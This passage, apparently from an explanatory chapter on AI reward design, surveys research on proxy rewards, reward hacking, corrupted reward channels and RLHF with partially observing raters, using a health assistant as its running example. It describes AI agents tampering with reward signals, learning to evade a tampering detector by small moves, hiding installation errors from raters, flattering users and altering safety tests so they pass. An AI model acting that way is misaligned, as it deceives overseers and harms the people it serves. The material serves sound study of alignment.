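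Builders of a health assistant could run the same check. If a cure scores 10, no change scores 0 and serious harm scores −50, training will favour a treatment that cures nine in ten patients and seriously harms the other over doing nothing. That might be acceptable for a deadly cancer, but not for two months of tiredness. The builders would have to ask doctors and patients, for each illness, how much risk they would accept for a given benefit, and set the penalties accordingly.

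### Points for progress

Designers often add points for behaviour that usually leads to a good outcome, a practice called *reward shaping*. It speeds up learning when the real reward comes late, such as at the end of a long drive. At least 13 of the 19 driving papers did this. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

In a simpler example from Knox, a robot has to reach a goal square on a grid. It gets one point for every step towards the goal and nothing for other steps, so it can score more by stepping back and forth forever than by arriving. Subtracting one point per step until it arrives solves the problem, because its total is then the negative of its travel time.

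In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described the best-known case of this kind. An agent trained on a boat-racing game went round in circles, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. People usually call this reward hacking, but Knox and colleagues find the term unfair to the agent because it correctly optimised a flawed reward.

A health assistant that earned a point whenever a user felt better than the week before would have a similar flaw. It would earn most from an illness that kept coming and going. Subtracting a point whenever the user felt worse would make the ups and downs cancel. This is roughly how *potential-based shaping* works. The designer assigns a value to each situation and rewards only changes in that value, so leaving a situation and returning to it earns nothing. Under certain assumptions, this shaping does not change which policy is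 best. A reward learned from feedback can also give points for a means as if it were the end.

Most designers look for such faults by trial and error. They train a system, watch what it does, adjust the reward and train again. Knox reports that 92% of 24 experienced practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. The method catches obvious loopholes, but it can also tailor a reward to one training algorithm and one set of test situations. In Knox's experiments, reward functions that did best in one set-up could do worse than others in a different one.

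### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out

Trial and error doesn't help much with things that the designers cannot measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically what happens to those things. The state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, and people's true utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where the cost $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy rewards only some of the attributes, and the AI changes the world in small steps until the proxy is as high as possible.

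If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy rewards. The proxy would rise, so the process could not have finished.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a platform that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The figures below follow these rules, but the starting point and a floor of zero are chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple.

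| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 each | 6.4 each | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Midway | 5.0 each | 5.0 each | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Up to the midpoint, the proxy works as its designers hoped. After that, it keeps rising while true utility falls, and the platform ends up worse than it began.

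Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when such a decline can become arbitrarily bad. Their condition is that for any level of utility $u$, the feasible states with utility at least $u$ form a *compact* set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than $u$. If this holds and the lower bound on an omitted attribute is low enough, optimising the proxy eventually drives true utility below any given level. If the condition fails, this isn't guaranteed for every proxy.

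Their remedy is to keep changing the proxy. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

which is how much utility a little more of the attribute brings for each unit of resources that it costs. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.17, and diversity and well-being have 0.08, so the designers are rewarding the right things for the time being. Midway, all four are at 0.10. Beyond that point the omitted attributes matter more, and the designers should stop or switch.

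Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that rewarding the most sensitive attributes raises true utility as long as the AI wastes no resources and does not move too far between revisions. If the AI may waste resources, only switching it off immediately is guaranteed to avoid a loss, because it might ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain. They also consider an AI that can hold the omitted attributes fixed. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, and adding regular updates leads to the best feasible state.

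But the designers left those attributes out because they could not measure them. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that updating the proxy requires knowing the sensitivity of every attribute, and that somebody who knew that would hardly need a proxy. Neth also finds the compactness condition both too weak and too strong. In his example, people care about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, true utility is $x+y$, and the budget is $2^x+2^y\le 20$. An AI that maximises happiness alone ends up with $x\approx 4.25$ and $y=0$. This is a clear loss if happiness and beauty both started at 3, but a slight gain if both started at 2. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. It also rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, even though proxies can fail there too.

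Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started. This condition is easier to think about in practice. For example, if a health assistant's reward ignores mental health, the builders can ask whether any improvement in physical health would make up for the complete loss of mental health. If not, the reward is safe only while something stops the optimisation. Like the original theorem, Neth's result is about the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

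Neth would settle for stopping whenever things get worse, which requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling. When an assistant's effects on health take a year to appear, even that is hard to know in time to stop.

### Proxies that are close but not exact

Neth's other objection is that the model covers only "subset proxies", which respond to some attributes and omit the rest. A proxy might instead include everything that matters but weigh it wrongly, or it might measure something that is only correlated with the goal. Most of the health assistant's proxies are of this last kind. A rating, for example, may be correlated with a user's health, but it is not a component of it.

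*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers proxies that leave nothing out and are almost right. In its model, researchers deploy an AI once its values pass a test of similarity to human values, and the AI then optimises the world with ever greater power. The paper calls a proxy *catastrophic* if optimising for it drives human value to its lowest possible level in the limit, whatever optimisation method the AI uses.

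Suppose first that there are finitely many states, that the test limits the share of states on which the AI's values may differ from the humans', and that people rate no state as perfect. A catastrophic proxy can then pass if the test allows even one disagreement. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. The AI's values match the humans' on three settings. On the fourth, which makes two trains collide, the humans' value is 0 and the AI's is 1. If people rate some states as perfect, the test can be a little looser and still rule out catastrophic proxies, because such a proxy must also misrate every perfect state.

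With a continuous range of states, some catastrophic proxy will pass any test of this kind, no matter how small a difference the test permits or how rarely it allows a larger one. The proof constructs such a proxy by adding a thin spike to the true values at the worst state. A random sample would almost never land on the spike, but a powerful enough optimiser ends up there.

They also prove a result about proxies that respond to every attribute people care about but trade them off at different rates than people do. Such a proxy still pushes the world towards states where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. But for any of those states, including the one people like least, there is a proxy that leads to it. A restaurant's AI rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

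These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist and can pass such tests, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the spiked proxy as "not particularly natural". Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible proxy, which their paper does not model.

The results also depend on the kind of test. If a proxy were never off by more than $\varepsilon$ on any state, then the true value of the state it scores highest would be at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best available, because the chosen state may be overrated by $\varepsilon$ and the best one underrated by $\varepsilon$. The catastrophic cases arise because the tests allow large errors as long as they are rare, and any audit that samples the health assistant's answers has the same weakness. The theorem about weights is perhaps the more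 practical warning, because builders who combine scores for accuracy, kindness and brevity could easily choose bad weights even if they leave nothing out.

### How much information a safe reward needs

If an imperfect proxy can be catastrophic, one might ask how much builders would have to specify to avoid it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a lower limit in bits. They study *consequentialist* rewards, which depend only on outcomes and not on how the AI brought them about. Their conditions are fairly specific:

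- The designers fix the reward before the AI learns about its environment.
- The AI knows its environment well enough to find the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- Fully optimising an arbitrary reward would end far worse than acting without any information.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent of one another and of which outcomes the AI can reach.

The third condition is what makes a catastrophe possible. A robot with a randomly initialised policy falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward might rearrange the world into something useless to people. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between these two levels. They prove that a proxy $\hat r$ can keep performance at or above the threshold only if

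$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D\big(V^\dagger\,\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big)$$

The left side is the information that the proxy carries about the true reward $r^*$. On the right, $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the AI optimises the best reward anyone could choose without information. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two biased coins that land heads with the given probabilities, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. $p$ is the chance that a capable AI could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so they need something like a list of about $1/p$ safe outcomes to make it likely that at least one is available.

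For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a billion. Then $D$ is about 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits of information about the true reward. Each comparison by a rater provides at most one bit, so no company could collect that much information from raters.

But 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes, far less than the text a large language model learns from, and some of that text is about what people value. Marklund and colleagues get a much larger figure for a coding agent, based on terabytes for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. Their figure holds only if safe outcomes are so rare that finding any one of them takes about as much information as describing a particular one. They may be right about some environments, but the theorem does not show that they are.

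The independence condition also inflates the bound, because it means the AI can't infer anything about one overdose from learning that another is harmful. A second theorem assumes that the AI generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound is still prohibitively large in their coding example, and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

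Their account of capability holds up better because it depends less on exact numbers. They describe a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. An incompetent agent would do little damage, since even getting a code change accepted takes some skill. A very capable agent with the same reward might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

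A result called "Goldilocks' Law" shows that limited capability can be useful as well as safe. However little information a proxy may carry, some proxy, optimised a moderate amount, does better than acting without information, provided that the policies that look equally good beforehand are not all equally good in fact. The limit on optimisation has the same form as the KL penalty in RLHF. The theorem doesn't give a method for finding the right amount of optimisation.

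Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most current systems stop training early and then run with fixed parameters, so they do not explicitly maximise a reward while in use. Whether such systems are safe remains an open question. Marklund and colleagues also expect that updating the reward during use, as people see what the AI does and answer its questions, would leave designers less to specify in advance.

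The builders of the health assistant may later let it order prescriptions, book tests and edit patients' records, and reward it for what happens to the patients. It would then have many more ways to exploit a flawed reward than when it only wrote answers. They should therefore repeat their checks whenever the system gains a new tool, even if the reward hasn't changed.

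## Choosing where the reward is read: the world, a sensor or a person

After the builders choose health as the goal, they still need something to compute the reward from. Suppose the user who has been tired for two months agrees to share more data. The company could take sleep data and step counts from her wrist tracker, use the assistant's own forecast of her health, or ask her how she feels. Each choice changes some links in the proxy chain and gives the assistant different ways to earn reward without improving her health.

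An *observer-anchored reward* depends on what a human observer perceives, feels or approves of, rather than on a sensor or a description of the world. This is a descriptive label, as the literature has no single name for such rewards. Some use reactions, such as a smile or a frown, which the person may not intend as feedback. Others use reports, such as a pain score, or approval of an answer or proposed action, such as the ratings in RLHF. The observer may be the person affected by the AI's advice or someone with no stake in it, such as a paid rater.

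| Where the reward is read | Example | What it removes from the chain | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor | Steps and sleep from a wrist tracker | The doctor's judgement, the rating and the reward model | The gap between health and what the device measures; false readings |
| The system's model of the world | The assistant's forecast of the user's health next year | The wait for the outcome; any gain from altering a reading | Errors in the forecast; a rule for finding "health" in the model |
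| A person | The user's expression, pain score or thumbs up | The need to list in advance everything that matters | What the person misses or misreports; the chance that the system changes the person |

Flattery doesn't affect a step tracker, but steps are only loosely related to health, and a tracker strapped to a dog would count the dog's steps. A forecast of the user's health avoids such false readings, but somebody has to find the part of the model that represents health, and a large neural network has no variable with that label. The user may notice something nobody thought to measure, such as that the advice would make her lose her job. But she can also overlook a great deal, and the assistant can influence what she thinks.

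These options overlap in practice, because a reward read from a person usually depends on a sensor too. For example, a smile reaches the training algorithm through a camera, and a rating reaches it through a button.

### Hibbard's machines that learn from happiness

In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines whose basic emotion would be love for all humans. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more capable machines, which would earn reward when people were happy and lose it when they were unhappy. The chain runs:

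people's welfare → their happiness → its outward signs → the recogniser's score → the machine's behaviour

In a draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asked whether the recogniser might treat a tiny picture of a smiley face like a smiling person. If it did, a superintelligent machine might fill the galaxy with such pictures. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a drawing from a face.

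Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, answered that labelled examples never settle how to classify something new. If a recogniser describes each face by ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible combinations. After people have labelled 1,000 of them, there are still more than 16 million ways to label the other 24, all of which fit the training data perfectly. The choice between them depends on how the recogniser generalises. People reject the smiley face because they know what they want the machine to do, and the labels don't contain that knowledge.

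Hibbard's charge of contradiction also confuses the machine's own understanding with the hard-wired recogniser that sets its reward. The machine may be able to tell a drawing from a person, but if the recogniser gives the drawing a high score, making drawings still earns reward. Hibbard's better reply was that recognisers would be more accurate than people by the time anyone could build a superintelligence. That has largely come true for ordinary pictures, and current image models easily distinguish a smiley from a face. But a powerful optimiser would search for the unusual images that the recogniser still scores too highly.

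Yudkowsky's other objection applies even if Hibbard's recogniser is perfect. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could wire their faces into a permanent smile, breaking the link between happiness and its outward signs. Hibbard had revised the proposal in 2004 so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's model of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the machine would then just mass-produce whatever it classified as agreement.

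Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, conceded a different mistake. By 2008 the goal had become people's "long-term life satisfaction", which the machine would learn to recognise. Hibbard now accepted that such a machine would maximise its reward by making people easier to satisfy, and considered the smiley-face argument moot. The 2012 objection concerns the link between people's welfare and their satisfaction, so it would apply even if the machine could read satisfaction directly from the brain.

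A health assistant could fail in all these ways. Its reward model might give high scores to phrases that satisfied users tend to write, even when the assistant has led them to write those phrases. The assistant might beg for a thumbs up. Or it might tell the tired user that everybody feels like this at her age, and she could be sincerely satisfied while her anaemia went untreated. Measuring her satisfaction more accurately would not reveal this last failure.

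### What a machine can read from a face

Hibbard's proposal left open how much a machine could learn from people's expressions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested this with 17 people who watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi gained six points for picking up a passenger, lost one for hitting a roadblock and five for hitting a parked car. The watchers' pay rose with the taxi's score, so the researchers knew what each of them wanted. The researchers told the watchers they were being recorded for research on their reactions, but did not ask them to teach the taxi.

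The researchers then trained a neural network to predict, from facial and head movements in a short video clip, which of the three events had just happened. The network received no information about the taxi. On episodes not used in training, it ranked the three events by value better than chance (p = 0.0024, so random guessing would do at least as well about once in 400 tries). Six of the researchers had tried a similar task by eye, and only one did significantly better than chance.

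Ten new people then watched a taxi that updated its estimate of the rewards from their faces as it drove. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a taxi that drove at random. In seven, the rewards it finally estimated as most likely were ones that lead to optimal driving. The researchers also adapted the network to a robot that sorts rubbish, using reactions from 14 of the original watchers. They used the averaged reactions to rank eight recorded trials, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct one.

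Faces therefore carry usable information about what people want, at least under favourable conditions. The watchers sat in an isolated room, paid attention to the screen and could see every success or crash as it happened, unlike someone reading health advice over breakfast. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that real observers are often busy with their own tasks, and that the taxi's actions had no large long-term consequences. The taxi could also affect people's faces only by driving, so the experiment could not test the failures that Yudkowsky and Hibbard described.

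### Rewards that the system can corrupt

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put sensor faults, misread people and hijacked rewards into one mathematical framework. Each state $s$ of the world has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

where $C_s$ is a corruption function, which can differ from state to state. Where nothing is wrong, it leaves the reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading.

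If corruption can take any form, no learning method does well in every world. Each world has a mirror world where a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$, but different corruption produces the same readings. The agent cannot tell the two apart. The robot, for example, cannot know whether the reading it gets in the shower is false or the one it gets for baking a cake. The agent therefore acts the same way in both worlds, and the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that its worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

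An agent can do very badly even if it treats its reward readings only as evidence about the true reward. Everitt and colleagues consider such an agent in a world where good states are common and the agent can reach any state and stay there. If 100 states could be corrupt and only two are, the agent can lose 0.99 points per step out of a possible 1, because it settles on the reading that seems most promising and has no way to check it.

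This happens because in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower corrupts the sensor, every reading about the shower is corrupt. The alternative, which Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* feedback, lets an agent in one state learn the reward of another.

The paper's simplest example has two states, A and B, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the reward the agent observes there. An ordinary agent observes 0 in A and 1 in B. Both readings may be right, but A could be worth 1, or B could be worth 0. An agent with decoupled feedback can learn about both states from either one. If it gets the same readings in both states, that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, they must be correct, because an error would mean that both states were corrupt.

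More generally, suppose at most $q$ states corrupt the feedback. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. With $q=3$, observations from seven states are enough, because at least four are correct and form a majority.

A user's rating at the end of a flattering conversation is a bit like the reading in the shower. A doctor who reads the transcript the next day can judge the same conversation without having been flattered. But the theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent gets its feedback, not on what the feedback is about. If a reassuring tone sways everyone who reads the transcript, six more doctors would make the same mistake. Everitt and colleagues accept that mistakes of this kind, such as systematic human misjudgement, probably need different assumptions.

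### Scoring plans with the current goal

Hibbard credited the general form of his 2012 objection to Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey proposed an agent that predicts the outcome of each plan and scores it with its current utility function. Suppose an assistant that can edit its own code considers adopting a scoring rule that always returns 100. It would rate this plan highly if it cared about its later scores, but would see no value in it if it judged the plan by its current concern for health, because nobody would get healthier. According to Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Dewey attributed the idea to earlier work by Nick Hay, and Everitt and others later analysed it as "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function).

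Reading the reward from the system's model of the world removes the incentive to tamper with the score, but it also preserves any mistake in the current goal. For example, an agent that valued smiles would resist an update that made it value happiness.

Builders usually want a system's goal to improve as it learns more about people. Dewey therefore let an agent weigh several possible utility functions by the evidence. But the agent may be able to choose which evidence it sees, a problem Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*.

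An assistant might help plan care for an unconscious patient without knowing whether he would want comfort or the longest possible life. His sister would say comfort, and his brother would say a long life. The assistant could score 9 out of 10 on comfort but only 4 on long life. If it adopts whichever goal it hears first, it will ask the sister, even if finding her delays treatment and lowers its score by a point under either goal, because 8 is still more than 4. The same care without the delay would have been better under both goals.

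Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent cannot push it in a chosen direction. Write $\rho(R\mid h)$ for the probability that the process gives to reward function $R$ after a history $h$. The process is unriggable if the average reward function it arrives at,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_R \rho(R\mid h)\,R\Big],$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ that the agent might follow. The assistant above fails this test, since asking the sister leads to one goal and asking the brother to another.

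A stricter condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that it learns facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot change. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds if the range of possible environments is rich enough. In the hospital case, the fact might be what the patient wanted before he lost consciousness, and the relatives' answers would only be evidence of it. If the assistant can already predict with certainty that the sister will say "comfort", hearing her say it should not change its estimate of what he wanted.

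Hibbard's machine could influence its goal because the goal was whatever would satisfy people later. Builders could instead fix the goal as what people valued before the machine acted, so that it would gain nothing by changing their values. But the machine would also ignore changes of mind that people reached on their own. For example, a patient who decides to stop chemotherapy after months of treatment would want her doctors to listen, but the machine would still follow her earlier wishes.

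### Feedback on actions the system did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) combined decoupled feedback with human approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other, and training uses only the supervisor's answer.

Suppose a supervisor would give three actions scores of 3, 1 and 0, and the third action presses a button that adds 10 to the next score. In ordinary training, pressing the button earns 10 points and beats the best action. With decoupled approval, the extra 10 points go to whichever action the agent happened to ask about. On average this raises all three scores equally, so the ranking stays the same. Uesato and colleagues prove that decoupling works for any corruption that adds the same amount whichever action the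 agent asks about. They also assume that the supervisor's approval already accounts for long-term consequences, because the agent optimises each step separately.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Most of the agents received feedback through pairs of movable blocks. The distance between the two blocks in a pair represented a score, so an agent could raise its score by pushing them. They counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent saw ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

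| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
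| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |

Much of the improvement came from approval itself, which cut tampering from 78% to 26% with Q-learning, a standard family of training algorithms. Agents trained on approval moved a block if they came across one on their usual route, but did not make detours to reach it. Decoupling then roughly halved the tampering rate. Some of the remaining tampering was probably accidental, because the agent with direct access to true rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks and still disturbed them in 6% of episodes.

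The detector raised the alarm in 98% of episodes with an agent that had never trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the alarm in 46% of episodes. A builder who adds a fraud detector to a health assistant's ratings should expect a similar result if training also penalises the assistant whenever the detector fires.

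The experiment did not test human judgement, because the supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards. The assumption about corruption is also doubtful for conversations. A joke that puts a user in a good mood might raise her rating of any advice by the same amount, and decoupling would cancel that effect. But if the assistant convinces her that supplements cure tiredness, she will rate only advice to take supplements more highly, and decoupling won't remove that bias.

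### Rewards from experience

Rewarding an AI for human approval has a drawback that Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, consider decisive. Raters usually judge an action before anyone knows its consequences, so a system trained on their judgement can't discover strategies that they underrate. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from *grounded* rewards, which come from the environment after the agent has acted. For example, a health assistant's reward could be based on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. People can be part of the environment too, as when a user reports how much a headache hurts after trying the assistant's advice.

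Since no single signal captures what a user wants, Silver and Sutton suggest a two-level reward. A neural network selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal, and the agent trains on the result. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network, so a small amount of human feedback can guide a large amount of learning. Silver and Sutton expect this to correct many mistakes gradually, before the mistakes do much damage, although they offer "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

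In the proxy chain, this places sensors inside an observer-anchored reward. Suppose the assistant can order prescriptions and earns reward for a low resting heart rate. Beta blockers lower the heart rate whether or not the patient needs them. They can also make the user tired, so she would probably complain, and the network would learn to give heart rate less weight. A sedative that lengthened her sleep and left her content would be harder to catch, because both levels of the reward would rise.

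Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the plan would fail with a sufficiently powerful agent. The agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user to increase recorded sleep. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could force the user to give good feedback. Byrnes does not think the two levels help, because however well the network selects among combinations of signals, it has no good option if a powerful agent would do harm in pursuit of every one of them.

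Silver and Sutton rely on people to notice problems and correct them. Byrnes agrees that this works today and will for some time, but expects it to fail once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its actions. They therefore disagree mainly about how long correction will remain possible. A company can easily retrain an assistant that only gives advice, and Byrnes's more violent examples do not apply to it. Those examples become more relevant if the assistant acts on its own for months with access to money and medical systems. Silver and Sutton hope to build agents of that sort, and concede that they would give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

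Byrnes also limits the argument to agents that learn nearly all their behaviour through reinforcement learning. Language models inherit many of their habits from human text, and Byrnes takes their apparent kindness, with caveats, as some evidence that they are safer.

*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) argues more generally that nearly all rewards depend only on what a system visibly does or on the state of the world. A penalty for lying is then in effect a penalty for getting caught, and training may teach the system to lie more carefully. A reward that depended partly on the system's thoughts might distinguish lying from getting caught. Byrnes believes that human social instincts work roughly like this, but does not yet have a design that would reproduce them in a machine. Reading the reward from inside the system would be a fourth option, in addition to the three in the table above,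 but it would add a link to the chain of proxies because someone would have to interpret the system's thoughts.

### Approving one act at a time

Paul Christiano proposed a different answer in the 2010s, the *approval-directed agent*, which does only what its supervisor would want. Byrnes explains its appeal with a comparison from the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that maximises a person's future evaluation has a reason to brainwash that person. If the person as they are now evaluates the plan instead, brainwashing gets a low score, because hardly anyone approves of being brainwashed. The method resembles Dewey's, with a person in place of the utility function, and it addresses the error that Hibbard conceded.

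Byrnes sees two open problems. The first is that nobody could inspect the billions of plans that such systems might consider, especially if the plans are in a form that people can't read. A learned imitation of the supervisor would have to judge most of them, and it would have the same weaknesses as a reward model. The second is that the supervisor may not understand a plan well enough to judge it, for example if it depends on physics not yet worked out. The supervisor's abilities would then limit the agent's, which is close to Silver and Sutton's complaint about raters.

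Byrnes finds some encouragement in human pride. Someone who admires an honest friend may refuse to fake honesty to that friend, because even considering it brings the friend's disapproval to mind. This suggests that a capable mind can work this way, though Byrnes does not present it as a plan for building one. A commenter on the essay objected that imagined approval might drift from what is good, with no feedback to correct it.

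Approving acts and rewarding outcomes therefore fail in different situations. Approval works well when a doctor can see why an act makes sense, such as ordering a blood test for a tired patient. If some odd combination of treatments would help her but no doctor expects it to, an assistant trained on approval will probably never suggest it. An assistant trained on outcomes might find the combination, but it might also find the sedative. Byrnes regards this as a dilemma, because going beyond human knowledge makes a strategy both useful and dangerous.

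The builders could compromise by showing the outcome data to the doctors who approve the advice, instead of training on the data directly. The doctors would learn which treatments had worked, and one of them would have to accept a suspicious tracker reading before it affected training. Progress would be slower, and the doctors' blind spots would remain.

### Whether a trained system would value its reward

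Many of these arguments assume that training produces a system that tries to maximise its reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, doubts this. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that the resulting policy need not represent the reward, let alone pursue it. On this view, a machine trained on smiles might learn to be polite and solve people's problems without valuing smiles for their own sake. Turner writes in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that assuming trained systems seek reward led to thousands of hours of misdirected work on theorems about power-seeking.

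Training on many different tasks may favour a general planner with a simple goal, since such a planner is more compact than many separate habits. But that goal could be anything that reliably accompanied reward during training.

Byrnes accepts part of Turner's point. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though it would be highly rewarding. They judge the plan to take it by the values they have already learned. Byrnes sees this as a further source of risk, because builders then can't tell what a system will want just by looking at the reward they wrote.

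Turner's argument weakens the prediction that any sufficiently capable system will try to seize control of its reward, and how often trained models pursue reward for its own sake is partly an empirical question. The argument is much less reassuring about flaws that a system runs into during training. The agents in the apple world pushed the blocks, the readings rose, and training made them more likely to push the blocks again, whether or not they valued high readings. Likewise, if an assistant gets better ratings when it plays down a user's symptoms, training will make it more likely to do so again, whatever it values.

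## What observers can and cannot judge

When builders base a reward on a person's ratings, they add a link to the chain of proxies whose error they can measure. To measure it, they need a rater's verdicts on a set of answers whose true quality they know, perhaps from a later blood test. The direction of the rater's mistakes matters as much as their size, because training favours overrated answers.

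### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater usually knows less than the system did about how an answer came about. The health assistant may have looked up the user's records, searched a database of drug interactions and lost its connection halfway through, while the rater reads only the final reply. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model such a rater in four steps:

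1. A course of events $s$ has a *true return* $G(s)$, the sum of the rewards for everything that happened.
2. The rater sees an *observation* $o$, such as a log or a final reply. Different courses of events can produce the same observation.
3. The rater forms a *belief* $B(s'\mid o)$, a probability for each course of events $s'$ that might lie behind the observation.
4. The rater gives *feedback* by comparing two observations. The choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the return that the rater expects in place of the true one.

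The apparent return of a course of events is therefore

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o)\,G(s')$$

Standard RLHF assumes the rater saw everything. Given unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns the return as it appears to the rater, $G_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the true return, $G$. Training then optimizes the policy to maximize that apparent return.

In the paper's main example, an AI agent sets up a computer for a user. It earns 1 point for installing a graphics card driver. It can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. This adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the agent hides a failure this way, the user loses 1 more point.

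Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who finds no mention of CUDA in the log thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried. The rater would then expect such a log to be worth −2 points, the average of 1 for stopping after the driver and −5 for a hidden failure.

| What the agent does | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |
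| Installs CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Showing errors is best for the user, but training on these ratings selects the agent that hides them, because a visible failure scores −4 and a silent log scores −2. Training stops selecting this agent only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated ratings, the agents changed their behaviour exactly where the theory predicts.

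More suspicion does not solve the problem, though. If the installation works only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the driver. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values a silent log at −4.4 points, while an agent that tries the installation openly gets −2.5. Training therefore favors the open attempt, even though it will probably fail, because it shows the rater that no failure was hidden.

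Lang and colleagues name both failures. They measure how much a rater overestimates or underestimates a policy's work on average, then compare that with the rater's average error for a reference policy, usually the one that is actually best.

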